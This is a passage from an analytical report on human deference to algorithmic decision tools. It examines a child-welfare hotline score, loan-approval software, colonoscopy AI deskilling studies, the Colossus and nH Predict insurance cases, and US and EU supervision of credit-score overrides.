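The model gave other staff confidence. All four hotline supervisors and some screeners used the score when they were unsure. One supervisor said a high score could settle an "iffy" case in favour of investigating. A screener found it useful when cultural differences might affect their view of a family, or when they could not tell whether their concern about a dirty house was really a moral judgement. Another thought decisions had become more consistent.

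This reliance may be rational, because someone who is unsure has the most to gain from a second assessment. However, workers found scores between about 10 and 14 hard to interpret and generally disregarded them, although they would have liked more help with those cases.

The German bank's newer consultants also welcomed its system. Many had moved from the front desk, where they greeted customers and filled in transfer forms, and could not have become consultants without the system. They valued the protection it gave them. One liked being able to show a customer the rejection and avoid a long argument. Another said you could not really make mistakes, because the system made the decision. They could also ask the system's supplier questions by live chat without revealing to colleagues what they did not know.

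That protection has drawbacks. Some newer consultants had trouble explaining rejections, and Strich and colleagues warn that staff without lending experience may not notice when the system is wrong.

The bank had good reasons to want more consistent decisions. It blamed high default rates partly on consultants' subjective judgements, and defaults fell after it introduced the system, although Strich and colleagues give no figures. They illustrate the old process with an imaginary consultant who lends $80,000 to a long-standing acquaintance despite his overdrafts and a loan from another bank. The new system rejects the same application because he has too much debt. The consultant would have lost discretion that she valued, but the bank might have avoided a bad loan.

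### Skill after sustained use of AI

Strich and colleagues write that such a system can "deskill" well-qualified staff, but they mean mainly that the job now requires less skill. They did not test whether consultants had become worse at judging loans, which would require comparing people's unaided work before and after a period of using the model. Many newer staff have no earlier period to compare. Four of the nine hotline screeners, for example, had never done the job without the model, so they may have had less chance to develop the skill.

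The evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. During the examination, AI systems can point out possible polyps, which are small growths that sometimes become cancerous. The studies below measured the effect of exposure to AI, but did not test what happens when an employer scores doctors on agreeing with it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. It compared unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4%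 to 22.4%. The margin of error for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, and that the heavier workload could explain the fall.

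A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The Polish study used a different measure, so the levels in the table cannot be compared directly between countries.

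| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but they showed no clear gain or loss in skill afterwards. Their overall detection rate rose from an original 31.9% to 36.3% in the last phase, partly because three of the seven, all with below-average rates from the start, did only 56 colonoscopies between them in that phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the rise almost disappeared. Extra practice over those months might have offset some harm from relying on AI, although they found no clear effect of time on detection.

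The Norwegian result does not rule out a moderate loss among experienced doctors. Its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which is close to the Polish result. Most of the doctors also performed only about 100 colonoscopies with AI, and none performed more than about 310, whereas an underwriter might see a model's recommendation on thousands of applications over several years.

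Scoring staff on agreement with the recommendation could plausibly worsen any loss of skill, because staff who gain nothing by forming their own view have less reason to practise. Neither colonoscopy study tested this. A lender could test it by periodically giving underwriters old applications whose repayment results it already knows, with the recommendation hidden. If underwriters who were scored on agreement became worse at identifying the loans that defaulted, while colleagues who used the same model without being scored this way did not, the scoring would be the likely cause.

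## Two insurance cases: Colossus at Allstate and nH Predict at naviHealth

Company documents and court records from two American insurance businesses show in more detail how staff worked with a model's estimates. Adjusters at the insurer Allstate used a program called Colossus to value injuries from car accidents. Case managers at naviHealth, which controls the cost of nursing-home care for health insurers, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need to stay. In both jobs, a lower figure saved the insurer money. Most of the evidence comes from regulators, journalists and people in dispute with the companies, so it covers contested cases much better than ordinary ones.

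### How Colossus valued an injury

Someone hurt in a car accident can usually claim two kinds of damages. Special damages cover documented costs, such as treatment and lost wages. General damages cover pain and suffering, which have no market price. Colossus estimates general damages.

Colossus began at an Australian insurer in the 1980s, according to *Insider tells how some insurance companies rig the system* (Bartelme, 2012). The insurer's claim costs were growing by 14% a year, and payments for similar injuries varied by more than 80%. Programmers studied how the best adjusters reached their decisions and wrote software to imitate them. Within a few years, payments for similar claims had become more consistent and their cost had stopped rising. A vice-president of the American vendor, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), also argued to CLM, an association for claims professionals, that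 the program made payments more consistent. Nearly a quarter of the 100 largest US insurers used it at the time.

The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) reproduces a 2010 agreement between state regulators and Allstate that describes the company's version of Colossus. An adjuster enters the injuries, the treatment and the prognosis. Colossus matches these to about 600 injury profiles, applies about 10,000 rules and gives the injury severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands for the gravest cases. A curve then converts the points into a range of dollar amounts. The adjuster also enters the special damages, which the program adds, and the claimant's share of the blame for the accident, which it deducts.

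For example, the curve might give $8,000 to $10,000 for a neck injury. With $4,000 of medical bills, the range becomes $12,000 to $14,000. If the adjuster decides that the claimant was 10% to blame, it falls to between $10,800 and $12,600. The recommended range therefore already depends on the adjuster's judgement, both in the choice of injury codes and in the 10% share of blame.

No later event shows whether the figure put on a person's pain was right, whereas a lender eventually learns whether a loan defaults. Romano and Hunter (2012), in *Low Ball*, a report for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, argue that jury verdicts come closest to showing this, and complain that some insurers leave them out of the data used to set the curve.

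### Tuning, and what happens when everyone complies

An insurer first sets the curve by asking experienced adjusters to value hypothetical claims and checking the results against past settlements. It then updates the curve as new settlements come in, which the industry calls tuning. Allstate tuned its curves every 12 to 18 months, separately for each of 119 regions.

The procedure that Allstate agreed with the regulators relies mainly on the payment rate, which is the total paid on a group of claims divided by the total Colossus recommended. Allstate aims for 1.00 and generally adjusts the curve if the rate falls below 0.98 or rises above 1.02. If adjusters in one region paid $1.05 million on claims for which Colossus had recommended $1 million, the curve there would normally go up.

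Overrides are therefore useful to the insurer because they show that a curve is out of date. An agreement measure would weaken that signal. Suppose adjusters using their own judgement would pay $10,000 for a certain injury, but the curve gives $8,000. If they all pay $10,000, the payment rate is 1.25 and the insurer raises the curve. If half of them pay $8,000 instead, the rate is 1.125 and the insurer raises it by less. If all of them pay $8,000, the rate is 1.00 and the curve appears to need no change.

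Compliance could even push the curve down. Romano and Hunter explain that the payment rate compares settlements with the top of the recommended range, and that the bottom is usually 20% lower. Take a range of $8,000 to $10,000, and a manager who insists that every settlement fall inside it. If settlements spread evenly across the range, they average $9,000 and the payment rate is 0.90. The insurer retunes so that the top of the range is $9,000, and after another round it is $8,100. Nobody has decided to pay injured people less. (The regulators found no such rule at Allstate, and claimants can refuse an offer, so this is a reason not to combine the two practices and not an account of what Allstate did.)

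The agreed procedure contains a partial safeguard. If a region goes two tuning periods in a row without an adjustment, Allstate's head office is to arrange a review of how staff there evaluate claims. That could catch a curve that looks right only because everyone follows it. The procedure also sensibly lets reviewers drop a settlement at least 50% above or below the recommendation only if factors Colossus does not consider heavily influenced the payment. Otherwise, the settlement stays in the data and helps adjust the curve.

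An insurer can also use tuning to cut payments deliberately. Mark Romano, the main writer of *Low Ball*, had been Allstate's top expert on Colossus and responsible for tuning it. He told Bartelme that when he applied Allstate's methods to Encompass, a business Allstate had acquired, payments fell by 18% in most of South Carolina and by 57% around Charleston. Allstate did not dispute his account, but said that regulators had examined its tuning methods and found no violations of state law.

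An adjuster who agreed with Colossus could therefore be agreeing with what similar claims had recently cost or with what management wanted them to cost, and would see the same kind of number either way.

### What the regulators found

In March 2009, state regulators began an examination of Allstate, led by Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York. They reviewed more than a million pages of documents and data on nearly two million claims, and interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees. The regulators wrote, in the text that the Idaho Department of Insurance adopted, that they had not identified "institutional issues involving underpayment of claims", but that Allstate's managers needed to oversee Colossus more closely.

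New York's regulators were blunter in public. According to Claims Journal, their superintendent said that Allstate had failed to tune Colossus consistently across its regions, though he stressed that there was no systemic underpayment. His deputy told Hemenway, a trade journalist, that Allstate's use of Colossus had not always reflected regional differences or recently settled claims, but he saw nothing wrong with the software as a concept.

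Allstate admitted no wrongdoing. It paid $10 million into a fund for more than 40 states to train examiners in claims software, agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus, and accepted new rules on tuning and auditing.

The finding on underpayment is based on aggregate data and documents. Examiners were to open individual claim files in a third phase, but the lead regulators decided this was unnecessary and made no finding about any particular payment. Comparing payments with recommendations in aggregate data can't show whether an adjuster entered a herniated disc as a mild sprain, because the recommendation would then be low and the payment would match it.

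The Consumer Federation made this one of its main criticisms. Romano and Hunter objected that the agreement mentions no review of how Allstate's staff entered data, and that the examiners never interviewed Romano. Romano told Bartelme that he had contacted one of the examiners, who replied that it was too late to use his information. In a letter to regulators, the Consumer Federation of America (2014) called the examination "flawed and ineffective". It argued that tuning is cumulative, so only starting again from fresh valuations, not better procedures, would remove the effects of earlier tuning. However, the payment-rate arithmetic suggests that an old cut would correct itself over a few rounds if adjusters paid what they thought fair, but would persist if they kept to the recommended range.

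Romano knew the system better than any other public critic, but he was not neutral. He had sued Allstate over medical leave and settled for a nominal amount, Yerak reports in *Former Allstate claims manager offers insight into computerized auto injury payouts*. He denied that the lawsuit explained his criticism. Allstate told Yerak that it paid customers and claimants fairly and on time.

### How insurers judged their adjusters

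At Allstate, an evaluation consultant, who was a second experienced employee, reviewed each injury file with the adjuster and set a settlement range. The adjuster negotiated within that range unless new information came up. The regulators found that Allstate settled over 90% of claims involving Colossus within the consultant's range. They found no evidence that Allstate required staff to settle within a range of the value Colossus gave the claim.

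The 90% shows that adjusters kept to a range set by one of the consultants, colleagues who had seen the Colossus figure but could depart from it. It does not measure how often adjusters agreed with the software, and the agreement does not state how often the consultants departed from the Colossus figure.

An internal Allstate memo, which Romano and Hunter quote from court records, gives more direct evidence that adjusters were measured against Colossus. It instructed managers to run reports comparing each adjuster's average settlement with the low and high ends of the Colossus range. The goal was for that average to equal the amount set in the evaluation process. According to the memo, Allstate had tuned Colossus to produce amounts about 20% below what its regions had been paying. The memo also said that adjusters could pay more if the amount was within their authority, but that managers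 would find most adjusters wanted to stay "within the Colossus range or below".

This is close to measuring each adjuster's agreement against a target. It is also consistent with the regulators' finding that there was no rule, because a regular report and a stated goal can create pressure without one, much as the monthly discussions of overrides did at Allegheny County's hotline. The quoted passage doesn't mention pay or discipline, and *Low Ball* gives no date for it, so it doesn't show how long the practice lasted or what happened to adjusters with high averages.

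Other insurers ranged from strict enforcement to leaving the decision with staff. Romano and Hunter quote a Westfield employee's notes on conversations with other insurers around 1999. According to the notes, Ohio Casualty took what the industry called the "hammer" approach, in which adjusters had to use Colossus for qualifying claims and stay within its range unless a manager granted a waiver. It also tied Colossus goals to compensation. Motorists Mutual rejected the hammer, but its staff needed a supervisor's approval to go above the range. St. Paul left the decision to the adjuster, although its reports could show who complied. The notes are brief and secondhand, but the speakers were describing their own practices to fellow insurers and had little reason to invent them.

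Rob Dietz, an adjuster at Farmers Insurance, told Bartelme that he and his colleagues were under constant pressure to stick to Colossus's figures even when they thought people deserved more. He left and went to work with trial lawyers.

Some adjusters stayed and learned to manage the program. Romano and Hunter quote a sales paper in which ISO, a rival vendor, said that Colossus saved about 20% at first but only 1% to 7% later. ISO attributed the drop to adjusters learning how to answer the program's questions to get the settlement they wanted. ISO had a motive to exaggerate, because it was selling a competing product that would record every attempt and alert a supervisor when an adjuster ran the same claim eight or ten times. But the behaviour ISO described resembles that of the German loan consultants who changed a customer's length of stay in the country, and an agreement measure would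 have missed it for the same reason.

Adjusters could also use the codes to lower the value of a claim. Romano and Hunter allege that some insurers trained staff to look for reasons to record a less serious injury than the doctor had diagnosed. This too would not change the agreement score.

### The promise about incentives

The New York regulator's summary of what Allstate promised about incentives differs from the signed agreement. In the summary, as Claims Journal reported it, the company would not give adjusters incentives to settle "at or near" the value Colossus recommended. That would rule out rewarding adjusters based on a measure of how closely they followed Colossus. In the signed agreement, however, Allstate promised not to provide incentives for settling "above or below" the recommended value.

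Taken literally, the signed wording forbids a bonus for underpaying but not one for matching the software. Allstate also promised not to require staff to settle solely on the program's value. That limits how far it could have gone, but rewarding staff for matching the value is different from requiring them to. It was the signed text that bound the company until the agreement expired at the end of 2015, though possibly nobody noticed the difference.

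Neither version covered the adjusters' superiors. Romano and Hunter say that many of them could earn bonuses, and that some head-office salaries, including Romano's, depended partly on the average cost of claims. A manager paid this way has a reason to press adjusters towards a low recommendation, even if the adjusters have no bonus to lose.

### From a patient's file to a payment denial

The naviHealth documents include a numerical target in an employee's written goals, which the public record on Allstate lacks. They concern Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer generally gains when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay.

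UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth managed nursing-home care for the plans of UnitedHealth, Humana and many smaller insurers, which together covered more than 15 million people. *Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of investigative articles for STAT, traced the process using internal documents and interviews with former staff.

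A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses into nH Predict and answers questions about the patient's daily life, such as how much trouble they have eating with a spoon or whether they can read a newspaper. nH Predict compares the answers with records of 6 million earlier patients and returns a predicted length of stay and a discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, it predicted a stay of 17 days.

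The case manager then follows the patient's progress and collects the medical records. As the predicted date approaches, she either asks for more time or recommends ending payment. A physician reviewer at naviHealth decides. If the reviewer denies further coverage, the patient can appeal, go home or pay the bill.

There was a reasonable case for estimating stays in advance. For decades some nursing homes had kept patients as long as possible and billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most people want to go home, where they also have a lower risk of infection. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that nH Predict helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs, but that they objected to how the company applied it.

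The prediction has a weakness as a standard of correctness, though, because it reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that stays also depend on family support, the layout of a patient's home and whether the patient can afford to pay. If earlier patients left because their money ran out, the model will predict short stays for people like them. Colossus had a similar weakness because its curve came from what insurers had previously paid. naviHealth had published no study of how accurate the predictions were.

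### The 3% and 1% targets

One case manager's written goals for 2023 included keeping the overall variance from the predicted length of stay below 1%. The limit for 2022 had been 3%. A presentation to a larger group of staff also listed the 1% target, with monthly results.

naviHealth calculated the variance across all of a case manager's patients. If nH Predict allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay for 101. Suppose each has a prediction of ten days, and one develops pneumonia and needs 15. The other nine now have 86 days instead of 90, so they must together use at least four fewer than predicted. Under the 3% limit, two fewer would have been enough.

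As Ross and Herman explain it, the target is an upper limit. A case manager whose ten patients used 90 days would not have exceeded it, although 90 is much further from the prediction than 101. An underwriter scored on agreement is marked down for overrides in either direction, but this case manager had to worry only about those that cost the insurer money.

The 2023 total also included "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. If one of the ten patients goes back to hospital after two days, eight unused days can go to the rest. So a relapse, which may mean that something went wrong, improves the case manager's figure. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, the move from 3% to 1% tightened the target less than it appears.

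Chance alone would often put a case manager over the limit. Ross and Herman interviewed one who had 27 patients. Suppose each patient is predicted to need 17 days, and the predictions are right on average but typically off by five days in either direction. The predicted total is 459 days, and 1% of that is less than five days. The actual total would typically vary by about 26 days, so it would exceed the 1% limit about 43% of the time even if every patient left at exactly the right moment. It would exceed a 3% limit about 30% of the time. Larger totals over a full year would smooth out some of this variation, but monthly results would mostly reflect chance.

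### Staff accounts and the company's replies

Three former case managers, two of them speaking anonymously, described the target as a real threat. The third, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said her managers told her to keep below 3% and later below 1%. naviHealth put her on a performance plan and dismissed her in 2023 for missing her goals. She said these included both the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines that her caseload made impossible to meet.

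All three said that naviHealth refused most of the requests for extra days that they dared to make. This suggests deference in the strict sense, since they had formed a view of the patient and suppressed it. The accounts don't establish how common this was, because Ross and Herman spoke to a handful of people at a large company, and those who leave unhappily are more likely to talk to a reporter.

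Lynch described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not yet climb the stairs at home when his predicted discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down stairs on his bottom. But Lynch also said that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him, so the rules, rather than the target, may have decided the outcome.

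naviHealth and its parent company rejected the central accusation. Their replies were that:

- physicians decide on denials using Medicare's coverage criteria, and nH Predict is only a guide for families and care providers
- the 1% target was one of several measures of performance, and the company did not use it alone to judge an employee
- supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed the target, and did not apply it to the care of individual patients.

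The target could still have affected decisions even if all of this is true. The case manager, who has the target, assembles the file that the physician works from, and the physician often works from her recommendation too. If the case manager decides not to ask for five more days, the physician may never learn that she thought the patient needed them. The statement about individual patients is arithmetically correct because the limit applied to a total, but a case manager can lower that total only by shortening some patients' stays.

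UnitedHealthcare's *Performance Assessment and Incentives* (2022), a policy for the insurer's own medical-management staff, forbids incentives for decisions that lead to too little care. It also makes the use of "support tools" part of each person's annual assessment, though using the tools need not mean agreeing with them. The policy does not name naviHealth.

Appeals gave naviHealth some information about mistakes. According to federal records cited by Ross and Herman, insurers or independent reviewers eventually reversed most of the nursing-home care denials that patients appealed. Many patients may never have appealed, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be much lower. Even so, naviHealth could have measured outcomes by scoring case managers on how often independent reviewers overturned their recommendations.

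naviHealth did track appeals for each case manager, but Lynch said that her supervisor complained about how many there were. Each appeal typically added several days to a stay. If those days counted towards the 1%, a case manager's score became worse when a patient appealed, even when the reviewer agreed with the patient. The company said it asked patients why they had appealed in order to improve its service.

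### Denials in the Senate report

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began an inquiry in May 2023, after the first of these articles, and obtained more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its majority staff published the results in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The report covers prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve care before it begins. Its main figures are for post-acute care, such as rehabilitation after a hospital stay.

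| UnitedHealthcare | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prior-authorisation requests for post-acute care denied | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

The denial rate for nursing facilities rose even faster, reaching nine times its 2019 level in 2022. The staff linked part of this increase to naviHealth, writing that these denials accelerated significantly once it began managing post-acute care for the insurer's members.

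These figures do not measure the effect of the 3% and 1% targets, because they cover requests to start a stay, while the targets concerned the length of stays already under way. The rate had also risen by half between 2020 and 2021, before the first year for which a target is documented. Both kinds of decision did involve nH Predict. A company presentation from January 2022 showed a naviHealth coordinator using it to choose where a patient should go after hospital.

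Automation could also have raised denials by catching unjustified requests. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that shortened reviews and increased denials. According to its minutes, an internal committee attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The summary of the inquiry includes no independent check of the company's explanation. The subcommittee's staff called the overall pattern troubling whether software or human discretion had produced it. They also warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" an algorithm's recommendations, even where an insurer uses the software only for approvals.

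### Separating the target from the pressure to cut costs

Any fall in payments or stays could have had several causes, because both companies were trying to spend less in more than one way. Allstate redesigned its claims process in the mid-1990s because its payments were rising faster than inflation, and brought in Colossus and the evaluation consultants at about the same time. naviHealth combined its target with heavy caseloads, audits of staff conversations with patients, and questions about every appeal. Until November 2023 it also stopped front-line staff from approving some kinds of request themselves.

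Insurers could cut costs without strictly measuring whether staff agreed with an algorithm. Motorists Mutual reported substantial savings from Colossus while rejecting the hammer approach. The Senate inquiry found that Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to assess such requests. CVS expected an AI programme aimed at nursing-facility spending to save more than $77 million over three years. The inquiry's summary does not mention a target at either company for staff agreement with a model.

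In June 2019, naviHealth's nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, and she lost her coverage on day 17. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Her coverage ended before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth and three years before the first documented target. In 2021, naviHealth case managers asked for longer stays for patients on intravenous antibiotics, but physician reviewers overruled them. The patients lost their coverage even though the case managers had not deferred to the algorithm. A supervisor acknowledged that one reviewer was not necessarily reading everything the case managers wrote. Ross and Herman do not report whether the physicians had targets of their own.

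Class actions against UnitedHealth (the Lokken case) and Humana may reveal more documents, but a court can find a denial unlawful without determining how much the target contributed to it.

naviHealth's own records could come closer to an answer. Every case manager faced the company's general wish to save money, but the target would have pressed hardest on those near the limit. In any month, some would have been at 0.9% and others well below zero because a few patients had gone home early. If the target changed decisions, those at 0.9% should have asked for fewer extensions than colleagues with room to spare, for patients with similar diagnoses and predictions. General cost pressure would have affected both groups alike. The comparison would need care, because a case manager near the limit may simply have sicker patients, who should need more extensions and would hide some of the effect.

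## Lending: supervision of overrides and responsibility for credit decisions

Allstate and naviHealth compared staff with a model to control their own costs. Banks have another reason to do this, because banking supervisors examine how often and why lending staff override a credit score.

### What counts as an override

The usual counts of high-side overrides (refusals above the cut-off score) and low-side overrides (approvals below it) are based only on the score. In *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, also defines overrides by a bank's other systematically applied criteria. Under the OCC's definition, approving an applicant who meets the cut-off score but exceeds the bank's limit on debt relative to income is a low-side override.

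The OCC applies the same terms to pricing. Charging a borrower more than the bank's policy indicates is a high-side override, and charging less is a low-side one. A lender that compared only approvals and refusals would miss the overrides of an underwriter who agreed with every "approve" but added half a point to the interest rate.

According to the FDIC manual, some banks also set a cut-off band, a range of scores within which staff review the application themselves. Scores inside the band produce no recommendation, so staff decisions there don't count as overrides. A bank that widens its band will therefore report fewer overrides even if its staff make the same decisions.

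### Why supervisors want a record

Under the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), US examiners request the number of high-side and low-side overrides, along with the bank's guidance to staff on when they may override. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was still using these procedures on a temporary basis in July 2026, according to its examination manual (CFPB, 2026). The procedures also include a checklist of good practice, such as monitoring how often staff make exceptions, but state that no law requires banks to follow it. US banks keep records of overrides and exceptions largely because they would struggle to answer examiners without them.

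A bank can use its record of overrides to test the model. Suppose a score predicts that 12% of applicants just below the cut-off would default. Underwriters approve 100 of them, choosing people with a good explanation for their past trouble, and only 4 default. If the bank mixes these loans into its general statistics, it may conclude that the score overstates the risk threefold and lower the cut-off for everyone. If it has marked them as low-side overrides, it can see that the 4% default rate comes from a hand-picked group.

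The record also helps lenders limit losses. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans above the cut-off, of which 3% default, and 500 low-side overrides, of which 12% default. The overrides make up less than 5% of its loans but a sixth of its defaults. The bank may accept the higher default rate for the sake of the 440 override borrowers who repay, but it needs these figures to decide.

Examiners compare overrides across groups to detect discrimination. For low-side overrides, they check whether the reasons for approving, say, white applicants also applied to any refused Black applicants with equal or higher scores. Suppose the cut-off is 600 and a bank approved a white applicant with 585 because a doctor's letter attributed the missed payments to illness. If the bank refused a Black applicant with 590 and a similar letter, it has to explain the difference. For high-side overrides, examiners check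 whether the reason for refusing a Black applicant also applied to white applicants whom the bank approved with equal or lower scores.

The general US rules on models have recently loosened. In April 2026 the three main banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes and using feedback from staff who work with the model, but it does not mention overrides. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had seen (OCC, 1997).

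EU law is more specific about overrides, though it deals with a different kind of score. Large banks can get permission to use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they need. An employee who improves a borrower's rating may therefore reduce the capital the bank has to hold against the loan. Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating, who approves it and each override they make. The bank must then analyse how the overridden loans perform, including how they perform for each person responsible. Article 174 requires people to review the model's ratings and take account of relevant information the model left out.

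This is an outcome measure for individual staff, required by banking law. Many individual results will be unreliable because the numbers are small, but the legislators chose to judge overrides by their results. They also treated human judgement as part of a sound rating system.

### How a record becomes a limit

These rules give managers several reasons to want fewer overrides, though none requires a bank to rate an underwriter lower for disagreeing with a model.

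The OCC's handbook lists "excessive overrides" as a sign of broad discretion that staff might use to discriminate, but doesn't define "excessive". Managers who don't know the limit have an incentive to stay well below it. On BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, someone asked whether examiners investigated lenders that overrode more than 10% of scores. The reply, which is undated, was that this was "more or less right", at least at the OCC, but that the written procedures contained no such figure and the threshold could change. An undated article on the same site discusses monitoring overrides under the heading "Stop Overrides".

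*Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, by the compliance vendor Asurity, quotes a Federal Reserve manual that treats having few exceptions to policy as a mark of strong risk management. Asurity classes overrides as exceptions. In the EU, the European Banking Authority goes further in its 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk, asking banks to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each rating model. It also treats a high number of overrides as a reason to improve the model, so a bank that only told its staff to override less would not be fully following the guidelines.

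A limit set for a whole bank also becomes stricter if a manager applies it to each person. Suppose a bank has 20 underwriters who handle 100 applications each, and it sends the most unusual ones to two specialists among them. The specialists override 40 recommendations each, and the other 18 underwriters override five each. The bank's override rate is 8.5%, which is within its 10% limit. If the manager applies the 10% limit to each underwriter, each specialist has to make 30 fewer overrides.

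Documentation also makes disagreement more work, because an underwriter who overrides a recommendation has to write down her reasons, while one who agrees often writes nothing. This extra work acts like the fixed penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where the first overrides to disappear are approvals against a "decline" recommendation. The work may be justified, since a bank can hardly check for discrimination without written reasons, but a lender could reduce the imbalance by also requiring a short note on a sample of cases where staff agreed.

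The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Baseline Review Modules* (2026) instruct examiners to look for features that may raise the risk of discrimination. These include discretion in underwriting and incentives created by performance goals, whether or not pay depends on them. A bank that sets a target for how often staff agree with the algorithm therefore reduces the risk from discretion but may add one from incentives.

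### The fair-lending case for less discretion

The case for limiting discretion is strongest for applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. The OCC warns that unequal treatment is more likely in this group because these are the applicants who benefit from extra help. An underwriter may telephone one applicant about a missing payslip and refuse another for the same omission. If the difference follows race or another protected characteristic, it can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate.

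Removing staff discretion also makes a bank's decisions easier to defend. Under the OCC's procedures, two applicants with different scored characteristics are not "similarly situated" if the score alone determines the decision, staff treated both the same way before scoring, and the scoring system is lawful. The bank then has no individual judgements to justify. Once underwriters can override the score, examiners may compare any approval below the cut-off with the refusals near it.

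A cap on overrides only partly addresses racial inequality in who receives them. Suppose 200 white and 200 Black applicants with similar records fall just below a bank's cut-off. Underwriters approve 30 of the white applicants and 16 of the Black applicants, overriding 11.5% of the recommendations to decline. If the bank caps overrides at 5% and staff cut back in proportion, they will approve about 13 white and 7 Black applicants. The gap falls from 14 people to 6, but a white applicant is still nearly twice as likely to get an exception. Clear rules about which explanations justify an override would address the inequality directly.

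Override counts also leave out discretion that staff use before scoring, as the German loan consultants did when they altered applicants' details. OCC examiners can check for this by comparing 50 refused applicants from a protected group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it, to see whether staff described their circumstances and helped them in the same way.

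The argument for less discretion also assumes that the model is fair. The OCC considers complex models, such as those built with machine learning, to have the highest inherent fair-lending risk of any scoring system. At Allegheny County's hotline, following the scores strictly would have widened the racial gap in investigations. According to the San Francisco Fed's collection, overrides can be important in "maximizing access to credit".

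Recent US changes have made it legally safer for lenders to follow the model. Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a group without adequate justification. An underwriter's uneven overrides usually raise questions of disparate treatment, while a cut-off score applied to every applicant usually raises questions of disparate impact.

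The OCC struck disparate impact from its handbook in July 2025. The FDIC followed in August and now looks only for disparate treatment (RegReport, *FDIC removes references to ‘disparate impact’*, 2025). A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The CFPB argued that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects found in other discrimination statutes (Winthrop & Weinstine, *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*). Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official, called the rule an invitation to discriminate and hoped that courts would reject it (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*).

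Under these rules, a lender still faces federal liability for inconsistent overrides, but less liability when a cut-off it applies to everyone affects some groups more than others. This gives its compliance staff another reason to prefer that lending staff follow the algorithm's recommendation. The incentive is weaker for mortgages, because disparate-impact claims survive under the Fair Housing Act, and for lenders in states whose own laws allow such claims (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). It should be strongest for credit cards, personal loans and car finance.

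### The reasons given for a refusal

Loan applicants in the United States have no general right to a human decision, but they can find out why a lender refused them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the lender must either give its specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they may ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

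A lender that rejects an applicant because of a score has to translate that score into reasons for the rejection notice. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for payment history and 30 for current debts, and applicants who just passed average 25 and 36. The shortfalls are 20 and 6, so payment history is the first reason on the notice.

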